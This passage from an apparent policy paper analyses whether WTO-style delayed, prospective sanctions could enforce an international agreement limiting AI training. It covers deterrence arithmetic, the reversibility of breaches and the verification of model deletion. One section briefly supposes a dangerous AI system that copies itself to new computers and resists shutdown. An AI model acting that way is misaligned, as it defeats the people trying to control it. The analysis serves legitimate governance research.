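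From the beginning, GATT members chose to wait before retaliating. In 1951 a working party found that American limits on dairy imports were serious enough to justify a response by the Netherlands and Denmark, but it advised them to give the United States a reasonable period to fix the problem. A year later the Netherlands asked to limit its imports of American wheat flour to 57,000 tons, and the members authorised a limit of 60,000. The Netherlands never applied the limit, and the members never authorised retaliation again under the GATT.

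Later decisions turned the delay into a procedure. In 1955 a working party rejected a proposal for permanent adjustments to the balance of concessions, because that would have treated compensating for a breach as equivalent to ending it. In 1962 a panel hearing Uruguay's complaints set out two stages. The violators would first be asked to withdraw their measures, and Uruguay could seek retaliation only if they did not. A 1965 note by the GATT Secretariat described these stages as the normal course of a dispute. Governments wrote them into a formal understanding in 1979, and the WTO's negotiators kept this structure.

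Vidigal argues that the Secretariat largely developed this system and that governments contributed less than people assume. His evidence seems to support a shared origin, since most of his examples come from panels and working parties, and governments approved the result in 1979. Either way, the prospective approach grew out of a small number of disputes about quotas, duties and subsidies. Nothing in that history suggests that anyone involved was considering an irreversible breach. The original GATT wording would arguably suit such a breach better, because it allowed members to authorise a response to a grave violation without first giving the violator time to comply.

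### Defences of the rule

One defence of the prospective rule is that governments often disagree in good faith about what a trade rule requires. A ruling may be the first clear statement of their duty, in which case charging them for earlier years would be harsh. The harm is also difficult to calculate. In the cotton case, Brazil asked for a total of US$2.681 billion and the arbitrators allowed US$294.7 million, after calculations that included a simulation of the world cotton market. Calculating harm back to the start of every breach would require still more guesswork.

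The argument about good faith is weak for a state that secretly trains a model above a fixed limit, such as the 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Scher and colleagues propose, because that state could hardly claim to have misread the rule. It might have a better claim under a ban on certain kinds of research, which would be harder to define. Harm would be harder to price for AI than for cotton, since no arbitrator could credibly estimate what other states lose when a rival gains a decisive capability. That is a reason to stop basing the sanction on the injury, but it doesn't justify ignoring the period before the ruling.

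Trade obligations are exchanges of concessions, so an injured state can respond in kind by withdrawing some of its own. In an AI agreement, the equivalent response would release the injured states from their own limits on training. They might think that fair, but it would spread the activity the agreement was meant to stop. The parties would need a different kind of sanction, such as tariffs or a refusal to supply chips, and the goal of restoring a balance of concessions gives little guidance on how large it should be.

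Another defence of the prospective rule is that it keeps governments focused on barriers that still exist. Companies depend on their governments to complain for them, and under Article 3.7 a government is supposed to judge whether a case would be fruitful before bringing it. If complainants could recover past losses, companies might press their governments to pursue old grievances for the money, even where the violator had already changed its policy. This is less of a worry for an AI agreement, which would probably produce very few cases, all of them serious. The greater danger is that a government would not complain at all, because the violator was an ally or because it feared the response, and a remedy limited to future harm would give it even less reason to try.

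The defence that matters most for an AI agreement starts from Vidigal's view that the purpose of retaliation is to end breaches. A sanction that ends when the violator complies gives it a reason to comply for as long as the sanction lasts. A penalty for past harm gives it no such reason, because it would owe the penalty whether it complied or not. Permanent measures can also outlive their purpose. In the 1960s the United States raised several tariffs after a panel valued the poultry exports it had lost to new European import rules, and one of them, a 25 per cent tariff on light trucks, was still in force sixty years later.

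In the cotton dispute, Brazil argued for stronger retaliation to induce compliance. For the re-enacted subsidies, the arbitrators answered that the treaty gave them no power to add anything for that reason. So WTO retaliation may end a breach, but nobody sets its level for that purpose.

The argument for a conditional sanction on an AI breach depends on whether the breach can still be stopped. A government three months into a forbidden training run might abandon it if that would lift the sanctions. If it faced the same penalty either way, it might as well finish. Once the run is finished, the other parties would gain very little by lifting their sanctions. An agreement could make the sanction conditional while a run was in progress and permanent once it finished, so that stopping early always brought a lighter penalty. This would help only if the other parties discovered the run and imposed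 the sanction before it ended.

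## Calculating whether a breach pays

A government that breaks a rule gains immediately, while a WTO sanction comes years later, if it comes at all. Whether the sanction deters the breach depends on the sanction's size, how late it begins, and how much the government cares about later years.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a breach gains a government *g* a year until a sanction begins, *L* years after the breach. From then on, the government is worse off by *s* a year than if it had kept the rule, and this loss continues indefinitely. Because *s* is a net figure, the sanction must cancel the yearly gain and impose a further loss of *s* a year if the government still has its illegal tariff in year *L*.

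Governments, like people, usually care less about later years than about the present one. The discount factor, *d*, measures this. If *d* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today and a dollar in two years is worth 81 cents (0.9 × 0.9). A dollar every year for ever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or ten dollars. The condition then takes three lines:

Gains before the sanction: *g* + *gd* + … + *gd*<sup>L−1</sup> = *g*(1 − *d*<sup>L</sup>)/(1 − *d*)

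Losses once it begins: *sd*<sup>L</sup> + *sd*<sup>L+1</sup> + … = *sd*<sup>L</sup>/(1 − *d*)

The losses match or exceed the gains if *sd*<sup>L</sup> ≥ *g*(1 − *d*<sup>L</sup>), which is the same as *d*<sup>L</sup> ≥ *g*/(*g* + *s*)

Suppose a breach earns a government US$100 million a year until a sanction begins, and the government then loses US$100 million a year. With *d* at 0.9, the breach pays only if the sanction takes more than about 6.6 years to begin. If it begins after five years, the gains are worth about US$410 million today and the losses about US$590 million. If it begins after eight years, the gains are worth about US$570 million and the losses about US$430 million. For a less patient government, with *d* at 0.7, the same sanction would have to begin within about 1.9 years to make the breach unprofitable.

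| Net yearly sanction (*s*) | Longest delay that still deters, *d* = 0.9 | Longest delay that still deters, *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the yearly gain | 3.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Equal to the yearly gain | 6.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Three times the yearly gain | 13.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Ten times the yearly gain | 22.8 years | 6.7 years |

A larger sanction can make up for delay, but it must be much larger if the government is impatient. In 2005–2009, a determined respondent could take 58 months. With that delay, *s* must be about two-thirds of the yearly gain if *d* is 0.9, and more than four and a half times the gain if *d* is 0.7. In 2015–2018, the respondent could take about 81 months, and a sanction equal to the gain would be slightly too small to deter even the more patient government.

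These figures assume that the sanction is certain. Brewster, citing a 1996 article by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, notes that it must be larger if the violator has some chance of escaping it. If the probability of being sanctioned is *p*, the condition becomes *d*<sup>L</sup> ≥ *g*/(*p*(*g* + *s*)). When *s* equals *g* and *p* is three in four, the tolerable delay falls from 6.6 years to 3.8. If *p* is one in two, the sanction would have to begin on the day of the breach.

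### Why governments discount heavily

Brewster points out that a firm that maximises profit has no reason to care when it pays damages, as long as the award carries the right rate of interest. Governments respond differently because the ministers who decide on a breach may not be the ones who suffer for it. A minister who protects steelworkers gets the credit this year, but if retaliation takes four years or more, it may well fall on a government run by that minister's opponents.

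The risk of losing office could lower ministers' discount factor to about 0.7. Suppose their factor would be 0.9 if they were sure of staying in office, but they have a 22 per cent chance of losing power each year and give no weight to anything that happens afterwards. Their factor is then 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7. With that yearly risk, they would stay in office for another four and a half years on average, which is not unusual in a democracy.

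Authoritarian leaders may look further ahead. Brewster thinks some of them expect to hold power for a decade or longer, but that they also discount distant costs because they cannot be certain of staying in power. A late sanction might therefore affect a secure autocrat more than an elected government near the end of its term.

Ministers probably do not ignore everything that happens after they leave office, since parties hope to return to power and civil servants stay on. Impatience also makes a breach less attractive if its reward comes late. Steel protection brings political benefits almost at once, but a forbidden AI programme might cost a great deal before it gave anyone an advantage. If that advantage took as long to arrive as the sanction, ministers would discount both equally.

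### Stalling and then withdrawing

The formula so far assumes that the sanction lasts, but a WTO violator can avoid it by complying just before retaliation begins. Brewster's *Shadow Unilateralism* (2009) calls this the "stall-and-withdraw" loophole.

No formal sanction of this kind, however large, can deter the violator, because it gains from the breach either way. If the sanctions would cost more than the measure brings in, the violator withdraws the measure before they start and keeps what it has already gained. If they would cost less, it keeps the measure and still gains every year. With a delay of 58 months, the gains it keeps are worth about four times the annual gain *g* to a government with a discount factor *d* of 0.9, and about 2.7 times *g* at 0.7.

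Litigation also costs money, but little by comparison. According to Brewster, a government can easily spend more than half a million dollars on private lawyers to bring a WTO case. A respondent that only wants to gain time can use its own staff instead.

Stalling also changes how governments bargain. In an ordinary lawsuit, the defendant pays something to avoid a trial. At the WTO, Brewster argues, the complainant may have to pay, because a respondent that settles early gives up years of gain. Few governments want to explain to voters why they are paying another country to keep its word, so even disputes with a fairly predictable result go to judgment. She offers this as a reason complainants win about 80 per cent of the time before the Appellate Body. Other scholars attribute the win rate to a free-trade bias among the judges.

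The win rate fits either explanation, but the American use of "zeroing", a method of calculating anti-dumping duties, lends her account some support. The United States kept defending zeroing in new cases after the Appellate Body had repeatedly found it illegal.

### The American steel tariffs of 2002–03

In March 2002 the United States imposed extra tariffs on imported steel and defended them as *safeguards*, temporary protections that WTO rules allow when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. A lawful safeguard can last up to four years, and the government must loosen it over time. If imports have risen in absolute terms, other members cannot respond with their own tariffs for the first three years.

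The European Communities and other members asked for consultations almost immediately. The panel ruled against the United States in July 2003, the Appellate Body upheld the ruling on 10 November, and the European Communities threatened retaliation. On 4 December the United States announced that it was removing the tariffs. It said that economic circumstances had changed and the safeguards were no longer needed, but also that it had averted a trade war.

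The threat came quickly because the United States had called its measure a safeguard. Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, injured members may respond as soon as a ruling finds that a safeguard breaks the rules. They don't have to wait for a compliance period, a compliance panel or an arbitration on the level of retaliation. In an earlier dispute over American protection for wheat gluten, the European side put duties of about 13 million euros on American corn gluten in January 2001, five days after the ruling against the United States became final.

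Brewster concludes that the United States would have done better to break the rules without claiming an excuse. It could then have used a compliance period of up to 15 months, followed by a compliance panel and an appeal, which together took an average of 12.1 months in 2000–2004. These steps could have added about 27 months to the 21 that the tariffs lasted. Brewster doubts that an openly illegal tariff would have hurt the American reputation much more, since most other governments had rejected the safeguard defence from the start.

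The steel case is good evidence that a credible threat can end a breach, but the threat did not prevent this one. By the formula, a lasting sanction equal to the yearly gain would have deterred the tariffs even with *d* at 0.7, because 21 months is just under the limit of 1.9 years. The conditional limit explains well why the government imposed them anyway, because the United States could keep 21 months of benefits and then escape the sanction by withdrawing the tariffs. It may also have expected to win the dispute, or to face retaliation worth much less than the protection.

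Brewster doesn't estimate the value of that protection. The withdrawal suggests only that by December 2003 the government no longer thought the remaining protection was worth a trade war. The case is also unusually favourable to deterrence in one respect, because retaliation threatened the same president who had imposed the tariffs, with an election less than a year away.

### Breach as a priced choice

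Some scholars don't think the WTO's rules were ever meant to deter every breach. Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, treat trade agreements as contracts between politicians who want to stay in power. When circumstances change, a promise can become politically ruinous to keep. If breaking it helps one government politically more than it hurts the others, all of them could be better off if the rules permitted the breach and made the violator compensate the others for the harm. Economists call this an *efficient breach*.

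Schwartz and Sykes distinguish two ways to protect a promise. Under a *property rule*, a government needs the consent of everyone it made the promise to before it can break it, and usually has to compensate them for agreeing. Under a *liability rule*, it can break the promise without their consent if it accepts a penalty equal to the harm. They argue that WTO members chose the liability rule because a property rule would have let any of the 144 members hold out for more compensation. They also argue that the WTO's sanctions were meant to lower the penalty for breach, because the unilateral retaliation that governments used in the last years of the GATT had become excessive and arbitration would cap it.

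Later events illustrated the theory. After Brazil won the right to retaliate over American cotton subsidies, the United States agreed to pay it about US$147 million a year in assistance, and Brazil held off retaliating. The payments in effect let the United States continue the subsidies until Congress reconsidered its farm legislation.

The trade lawyer John Jackson, in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports* (2004), asks whether a losing state must comply or may "buy out" of the ruling. According to Brewster, he concedes that the remedy does not deter breach but denies that it gives governments an option to refuse compliance. In earlier work he pointed out that the DSU describes retaliation as temporary and full compliance as preferred. Schwartz and Sykes reply that "preferred" is a weak word, and that members who wanted to make compliance mandatory would have imposed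 a larger penalty. Sebastian (2007), in *World Trade Organization Remedies and the Assessment of Proportionality*, finds the system hard to justify as a way of securing compliance or encouraging efficient conduct, and thinks its real value is in stopping retaliation from escalating.

Delay creates a problem for the efficient-breach theory even on its own terms. WTO retaliation should match the complainant's injury, so a violator that faced it from the first day would breach only if it gained more than the complainant lost. If retaliation starts after 58 months, a violator that keeps its measure still gains overall unless the injury is at least 1.7 times its gain with *d* at 0.9, or 5.6 times with *d* at 0.7. Many of the breaches that delayed retaliation permits would therefore be inefficient. Schwartz and Sykes themselves conclude that formal sanctions do little to prevent inefficient breaches,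 and that prevention comes mostly from other pressures.

The choice between the two rules looks different for an AI agreement. Trachtman (2005), in *Ubi Remedium, Ibi Ius at the WTO*, a draft paper sympathetic to efficient breach in trade, contrasts trade law with the prohibitions on genocide and torture, which states must obey however burdensome compliance is. A ban on training dangerous AI systems seems closer to those prohibitions. The hold-out problem would also be a much weaker objection, because the parties to such a ban might want each member to be able to refuse permission for a forbidden training run.

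### Why most members comply anyway

Most states that lose WTO disputes eventually comply. Taylor's *Beyond Retaliation* (2017) cites one estimate of 83 per cent for the first decade and another of 85 to 95 per cent, and counts only eleven disputes that went as far as retaliation or beyond. But these rates measure how states respond to rulings, and a state can count as having complied even if it stalls for years before withdrawing its measure, as the United States did in the steel case. The United States was the respondent in seven of Taylor's ten case studies, and the European Union in two. States of that size would pose the greatest threat to an AI agreement.

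Breaches that never happen would be better evidence of deterrence, but they are much harder to count. Average tariffs in developed countries fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1947 to about 5 per cent by the end of the GATT, which had no effective sanctions. Schwartz and Sykes know of no allegation in that period that a government had flagrantly raised a tariff above its agreed limit.

Bown (2002), less charitably, describes disputes over deliberate violations as frequent. The WTO had received more than 240 complaints by 2001, but many were good-faith disagreements about what the rules require, so the total doesn't show how common deliberate violations were. Wu (2015), in *Rethinking the Temporary Breach Puzzle in International Trade Law*, asks why governments don't use the WTO's "free pass" for temporary breaches more often. His question suggests that something other than formal sanctions is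 holding them back.

Schwartz and Sykes suggest that domestic politics helps keep countries from breaching trade agreements. Once a country opens its market, its formerly protected industries shrink and lobby less, while manufacturers that use cheap imports lobby to keep the market open. An AI agreement might not have the same political support. As computing power became cheaper, a forbidden training run would cost less, and the temptation to start one could grow.

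Reputation matters too, since a government that cheats on trade may find others less willing to make deals with it on security or anything else. Kovenock and Thursby's economic model in *GATT Dispute Settlement and Cooperation* includes a cost of this general kind, called "international obligation", which a government incurs for breaking an explicit agreement, in addition to any retaliation. Mitchell (1997), in *GATT, Dispute Settlement and Cooperation*, argues that this cost is necessary to enforce the GATT or the WTO, and not just a supplement to dispute settlement. Kovenock and Thursby (1997), in *GATT, dispute settlement and cooperation*, reply that governments had also often retaliated outside the GATT's rules. Such retaliation can start much sooner, but as Brewster notes, its force depends on the power of the injured state, and a government can use it against lawful policies as well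 as illegal ones.

The arithmetic supports Mitchell when a violator plans to stall and then withdraw. The violator then faces no formal sanction, so deterring it requires an immediate cost greater than its whole gain from the delay. An impatient government values that gain less, so it is easier to deter with an immediate cost, though harder to deter with a late sanction.

Brewster finds that most of the damage to a government's reputation comes late. A complaint does little harm because the respondent might win. An adverse ruling does somewhat more, and refusing to comply at the end does the most. A government that stalls and then withdraws never reaches that last stage. A government that trained a forbidden model in secret would also suffer no harm to its reputation until someone found out, and if it expected to keep the secret for years, it would discount that harm just as it discounts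 a late sanction.

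## Sorting AI breaches by whether they can be undone

A state could end some breaches of an AI agreement as cleanly as it can withdraw a tariff, but others would leave it with something it could not give back. A WTO panel tells the losing state to "bring the measure into conformity" with its obligations. One way to sort AI breaches is by what a state could do to obey that instruction and what damage would remain afterward.

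Most of the breaches in the table come from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It would limit training and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about US$500,000 in 2025. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Breach | What the state could do to conform | What would remain | Class |
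|---|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete report | File it | Time the other parties lost | Reversible |
| Refused inspection | Admit the inspectors | Gaps in the evidence | Reversible |
| Undeclared chips | Declare them and move them to a monitored site | The results of whatever they computed | Reversible |
| Forbidden training run, unfinished | Stop it | Partly trained versions saved along the way | Partly reversible |
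| Model trained above the limit and kept private | Delete every copy | Knowledge gained in training, and doubt about hidden copies | Partly reversible |
| Published weights | Withdraw the original | Copies on other people's computers | Irreversible |
| Research insight that has spread | Stop the research | Everyone who has learned it | Irreversible |
| Catastrophe | Stop whatever caused it | The damage | Irreversible |
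| Decisive lead | Give up the system, if it were willing | The position it had already won | Irreversible |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement with three others, rates two of them as harder to reverse than they are in the table. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, because he means chips spread across many countries, not one hidden cluster. He rates the development of a "catastrophically dangerous" model as almost impossible to reverse. The term covers models that could cause catastrophic harm, help build models that could, or do either after modification.

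The draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would cover many much less dangerous models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, took about five times that many operations. If a state trained a similar model in breach, the other parties would lose very little even if it never deleted its copy. The partly reversible class is therefore broad, and training the most dangerous models in it is nearly as hard to undo as the breaches below it in the table.

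### Breaches that a state can put right

A state that fails to file a report or locks inspectors out of a building can undo the breach whenever it chooses. These breaches are also easy to prove. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, or could presume that a state refusing inspection is hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A panel would then not need to find out what had happened inside the building.

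Undeclared chips are harder to put right. Barnett thinks a state could still bring hidden facilities under monitoring, given enough political will, but that wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible. He also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect. In each case, the worry is what the state did before it complied. A state that kept inspectors out of an empty building for a year did little harm, but one that trained a forbidden model there can admit the inspectors, comply fully with the ruling on inspections and keep the model.

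### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required several companies to destroy AI models. It began in 2019 with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data taken from Facebook. Wilf-Townsend explains in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that deleting unlawfully obtained data is often not enough, because the company can keep using the models it built with that data.

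The best-documented case is Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever and developed face-recognition software from its users' pictures. The FTC's 2021 settlement with the company, *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave it 90 days to destroy any model it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric data. Everalbum had to confirm the destruction in writing under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand further records and interview any employee who agreed to talk. The order did not provide for a search of the company's computers, although the FTC kept its general power to compel evidence.

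The company, by then renamed Paravision, mentioned the deletion in one sentence of its compliance report, saying it had submitted the required statements on time. The law firm Mintz (2024) cites the report as evidence that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but it shows only that the company swore to the destruction. That is some evidence, because an executive who lies under oath risks prison. An official who lied to foreign inspectors on the government's instructions would not face that risk at home.

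Deletion did not put Paravision out of business. In the same report, the company described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world and said it had trained its current products on other images, including public datasets and photographs it had bought. The order required no payment, and the company kept its engineers and what they had learned from the deleted models. It is unclear from the report how much that knowledge helped, but a state ordered to delete a forbidden model would keep the same kind of advantage.

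Later cases extended the remedy without changing how the FTC checked compliance. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay US$1.5 million and delete any models built on data they had collected from children, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). Under a settlement the FTC announced in December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to instruct third parties that had received its data to delete the models they had trained on it. The settlement probably gave the FTC little direct power over those third parties.

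The most recent case took the longest to resolve. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave user photographs to Clarifai, an AI company, which used them to train face-recognition models. The FTC opened an investigation after a newspaper article in 2019, went to court for documents in 2022 and settled with OkCupid in March 2026. The settlement only restricted future conduct and imposed no civil penalty, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, said the next month that it had deleted three million photographs and the models trained on them. According to CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, it did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Clarifai announced the deletion nearly twelve years after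 it received the photographs, and it kept anything it had earned from the models.

All these companies deleted their models by agreement. No court had ruled on the remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote, so the cases are little evidence of how it would work against a defendant determined to resist. His main objection is that the FTC applies a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must destroy a whole model even if the unlawful data contributed almost nothing to it. This objection would matter less in an AI agreement that limits operations, because the whole model would be the product of the breach. The problem would return if a state used the forbidden model to help train smaller, permitted ones, and hospitals or schools came to rely on them. An order without the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording would let the state delete the original and keep the smaller models, while an order with it could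 harm many people who had done nothing wrong.

The FTC cases show that a forward-looking remedy can cover a model that already exists. Margot Kaminski, reviewing Wilf-Townsend's article for the online legal journal Jotwell, reports his argument that deletion is prospective. The FTC may therefore still be able to order it, even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency could not use its injunction power to recover past profits. An AI agreement with WTO-style remedies could also provide for deletion, as long as it banned possessing the model as well as training it.

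### What inspectors could confirm

Inspectors would be most likely to detect a past training run if the parties had installed monitoring equipment before it began. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for a working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, describe chips that log their own activity and devices that record the data passing between chips. Inspectors could rerun parts of a declared training run on trusted computers to see whether the results matched. They could also use power meters to estimate how much computing a site had done. An estimate far above the state's declared total would suggest a hidden run.

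Baker and colleagues expect that states can get around the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, inspectors would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. One engineer with documents might be enough to prove that a run took place, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these sources unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

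Confirming that a state had deleted the finished model would be much harder. Barnett calls this "an unsolved problem". Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves versions along the way. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even tamper-proof logs wouldn't prove deletion, because someone could recover the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off, which would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

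An honest state would also be unable to prove that it had deleted everything. This weakens any sanction that is supposed to end when the violator complies. The other parties would have to either lift the sanction on the violator's word, which would let a dishonest state escape it, or keep it in place, which would leave an honest state with nothing to gain by deleting.

Hidden copies would be difficult to find because the methods Baker and colleagues describe track the use of thousands of chips over several months. A copy in storage uses no chips, and Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few. He proposes monitoring how the developer uses its chips and watching for attempts to copy the weights elsewhere, though he admits that someone might have moved a copy before the surveillance began.

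Still, inspectors might limit what a state gained from a copy they couldn't find. A few chips can serve only a few users, so a government that wanted the model to run a large part of its economy or armed forces would need far more chips, and inspectors could look for those. This would help less with a model that could do AI research, since Barnett thinks such a model could speed up progress just by running.

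### Breaches that no order can reach

A state that has published a model's weights can take down the file, but it cannot make strangers delete their downloads. If it shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

Research insights spread more easily still, and they make deletion less useful. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a state deletes a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, but keeps improving its methods at those rates. Two years later, it could match the model with about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the slower rate, just above the draft agreement's limit, or about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> at the faster rate,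 which would not need approval. These estimates come from years without research restrictions, which should slow progress, so the example shows the worst case for deletion.

Some catastrophes would also continue after the state stopped the conduct that caused them. Barnett considers a dangerous AI system that can copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown. He cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, of responses as extreme as using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, and thinks even these might not work.

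A decisive lead is irreversible for a different reason. The state might well be able to switch off the system that gave it the lead, but it could ignore what the others wanted. Whether the delays described earlier are acceptable depends heavily on how soon a state could reach that position. Barnett warns that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. The parties therefore could not safely wait for proof that a breach had become irreversible before treating it as urgent.

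### Orders to stop and orders to pay

Legal remedies have long depended on whether money can repair the harm. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) distinguished property rules from liability rules, a distinction that Schwartz and Sykes later applied to the WTO. A property rule forbids infringing a right without the holder's consent, and courts enforce it with an order to stop. A liability rule requires only that the infringer pay damages. Damages work when a court can put a price on the loss, as with a steel mill's lost sales. American and English courts generally grant an order to stop when money would not be an adequate remedy.

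Calabresi and Melamed also explain that if thieves only had to pay for what they took, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule at will, so the punishment has to be greater than the value of the stolen goods. WTO retaliation includes no such extra penalty, so although the ruling is worded as an order to stop, in practice it works much more like a price. For a decisive lead, nobody could calculate that price or be sure of collecting it.

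The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that people should be willing to pay something to keep their options open when a harm cannot be undone. He also warns that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. In an AI agreement, wrongly halting a training run would usually do less harm than wrongly letting a forbidden one finish. A state that had to halt could restart from a saved version and would lose some months, while the other states might never recover from a forbidden run. This favours an order to stop while the run is still going, which the WTO's procedure cannot provide in time.

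The WTO's slow remedy would be tolerable for a small group of disputes. These might include a late report about a site that inspectors already monitor, a disagreement about how to count a new type of chip, or a complaint that one party isn't paying its share of the monitoring costs. A five-year case would be a nuisance, but the parties could still end up roughly where the agreement intended. Undeclared chips would belong in this group only if inspectors could show that the state had not used them for forbidden work.

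Refused inspections would not belong there, even though a state can end a refusal in a day. If a state could keep inspectors out for the 58 months of delay that a determined WTO respondent could gain, it would have time to hide almost any other breach in the table. A refusal is also the breach that a panel could confirm fastest, so an agreement could reasonably attach its quickest sanctions to it.

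## Comparing the sanction's arrival with the time a breach needs

How fast a sanction must be depends on how long the violator needs to get what it wants. The other parties can still change the outcome if they discover the breach and respond to it before then. Otherwise, the violator already has its gain when the sanction starts. The *response window* is the time in which the other parties can still respond effectively.

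*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper by one economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this window for two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Gan used Anthropic's AI system, Claude, to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked the output himself. Several of his main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, and most of the others are his own assumptions. He calls the calibration illustrative. His figures help show which delays matter and roughly how much, but they are not a forecast of how long a real government would have.

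### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan imagines a leading country and a follower whose AI systems are six months behind. Both stop making their systems more capable. Then the follower secretly starts again while the leader, unaware, stays paused. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast at first and fades as the follower gets close. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed *a*, the gap at the start is *G*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, the time to catch up is

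*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

In the full simulation, the follower's research also speeds up because better models help with research. Gan chose the parameters so that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. It requires diffusion to supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, a share Gan inferred from the 12 months and did not measure.

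The 12 months apply only to a breach on the first day of the pause. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. He also assumes that four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats after a year starts with the same models as one that cheats on the first day, but does its own research twice as fast. It catches up in 8.61 months, and a follower that cheats after two years catches up in 5.74 months.

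An agreement survives a secret breach, in the sense that the leader is still ahead when it responds, if

detection delay + response time < catch-up time

If the pause is due to end before the leader could respond, the time left in the pause replaces the left-hand side, because the leader would resume then anyway. Gan gives an example in which a fixed detection standard fails. The parties promise to detect any breach within a year, which is fast enough at the start of the pause. The follower cheats in month 12 of a 24-month pause, and inspectors find out ten months later. This meets the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the inspectors found out.

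The follower in this example is weak. Its own research runs as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow, and it depends on diffusion for the rest of its progress. Gan also considers a rival that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and needs no diffusion. At the start of the pause, that rival would need 4.4 months to catch up. The table gives all times in months.

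| Month in which the breach begins | Catch-up time, main example | Time left if detection takes three months | Catch-up time, rival with equal computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 5.6 | 2.37 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 2.7 | 1.22 |

A rival with equal computing power that started in month 12 would catch up before anyone discovered the breach. Governments could lengthen these times only slightly. Gan estimates that halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, would add 2.9 months to the 12. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as restrictions on chip sales might do, would add 1.3 months.

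### Why 6.89 months is the minimum

Even if the leader can respond in time, the follower must still prefer compliance, and both countries must think the monitoring is worth its cost. Gan uses a small game to find when these conditions hold. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one breaks out and the other never responds, the violator gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other country discovers the violation in time, both end up racing.

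If the chance of timely discovery is 32 per cent, the violator can expect 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no more than it would get by complying. So deterrence in this game needs only a 32 per cent chance of discovery. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which leaves the leader badly exposed.

The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 per cent. Gan assumes that discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so a window of *w* months requires an *m* of at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither would pay more than 1.5, the difference between keeping the pause and racing, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if

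*w* ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months

In the main example, the window falls below the 6.89 minimum in month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter a breach, but monitoring would cost them more than the agreement was worth. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much. Gan admits he has no evidence for how much he assumes governments value survival and strategic control, so the figure of 6.89 is much less certain than the claim that some minimum exists.

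The leader's response time comes out of the same window. Subtracting 6.89 months from the catch-up time gives the longest response time the agreement can tolerate: 5.1 months for a breach on the first day and 1.7 months for one in month 12. A response as slow as a full WTO case would leave no window on any day of the pause, however good the monitoring.

### A breach in month 12 of a 36-month pause

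Suppose two countries agree to pause for 36 months, and in month 12 the follower secretly starts a forbidden training programme. Assume the leader discovers it three months later. By Gan's figures, the follower needs 8.61 months to catch up, so the leader has about 5.6 months left to respond. If the leader does nothing, the follower draws level between months 20 and 21, more than 15 months before the pause is due to end.

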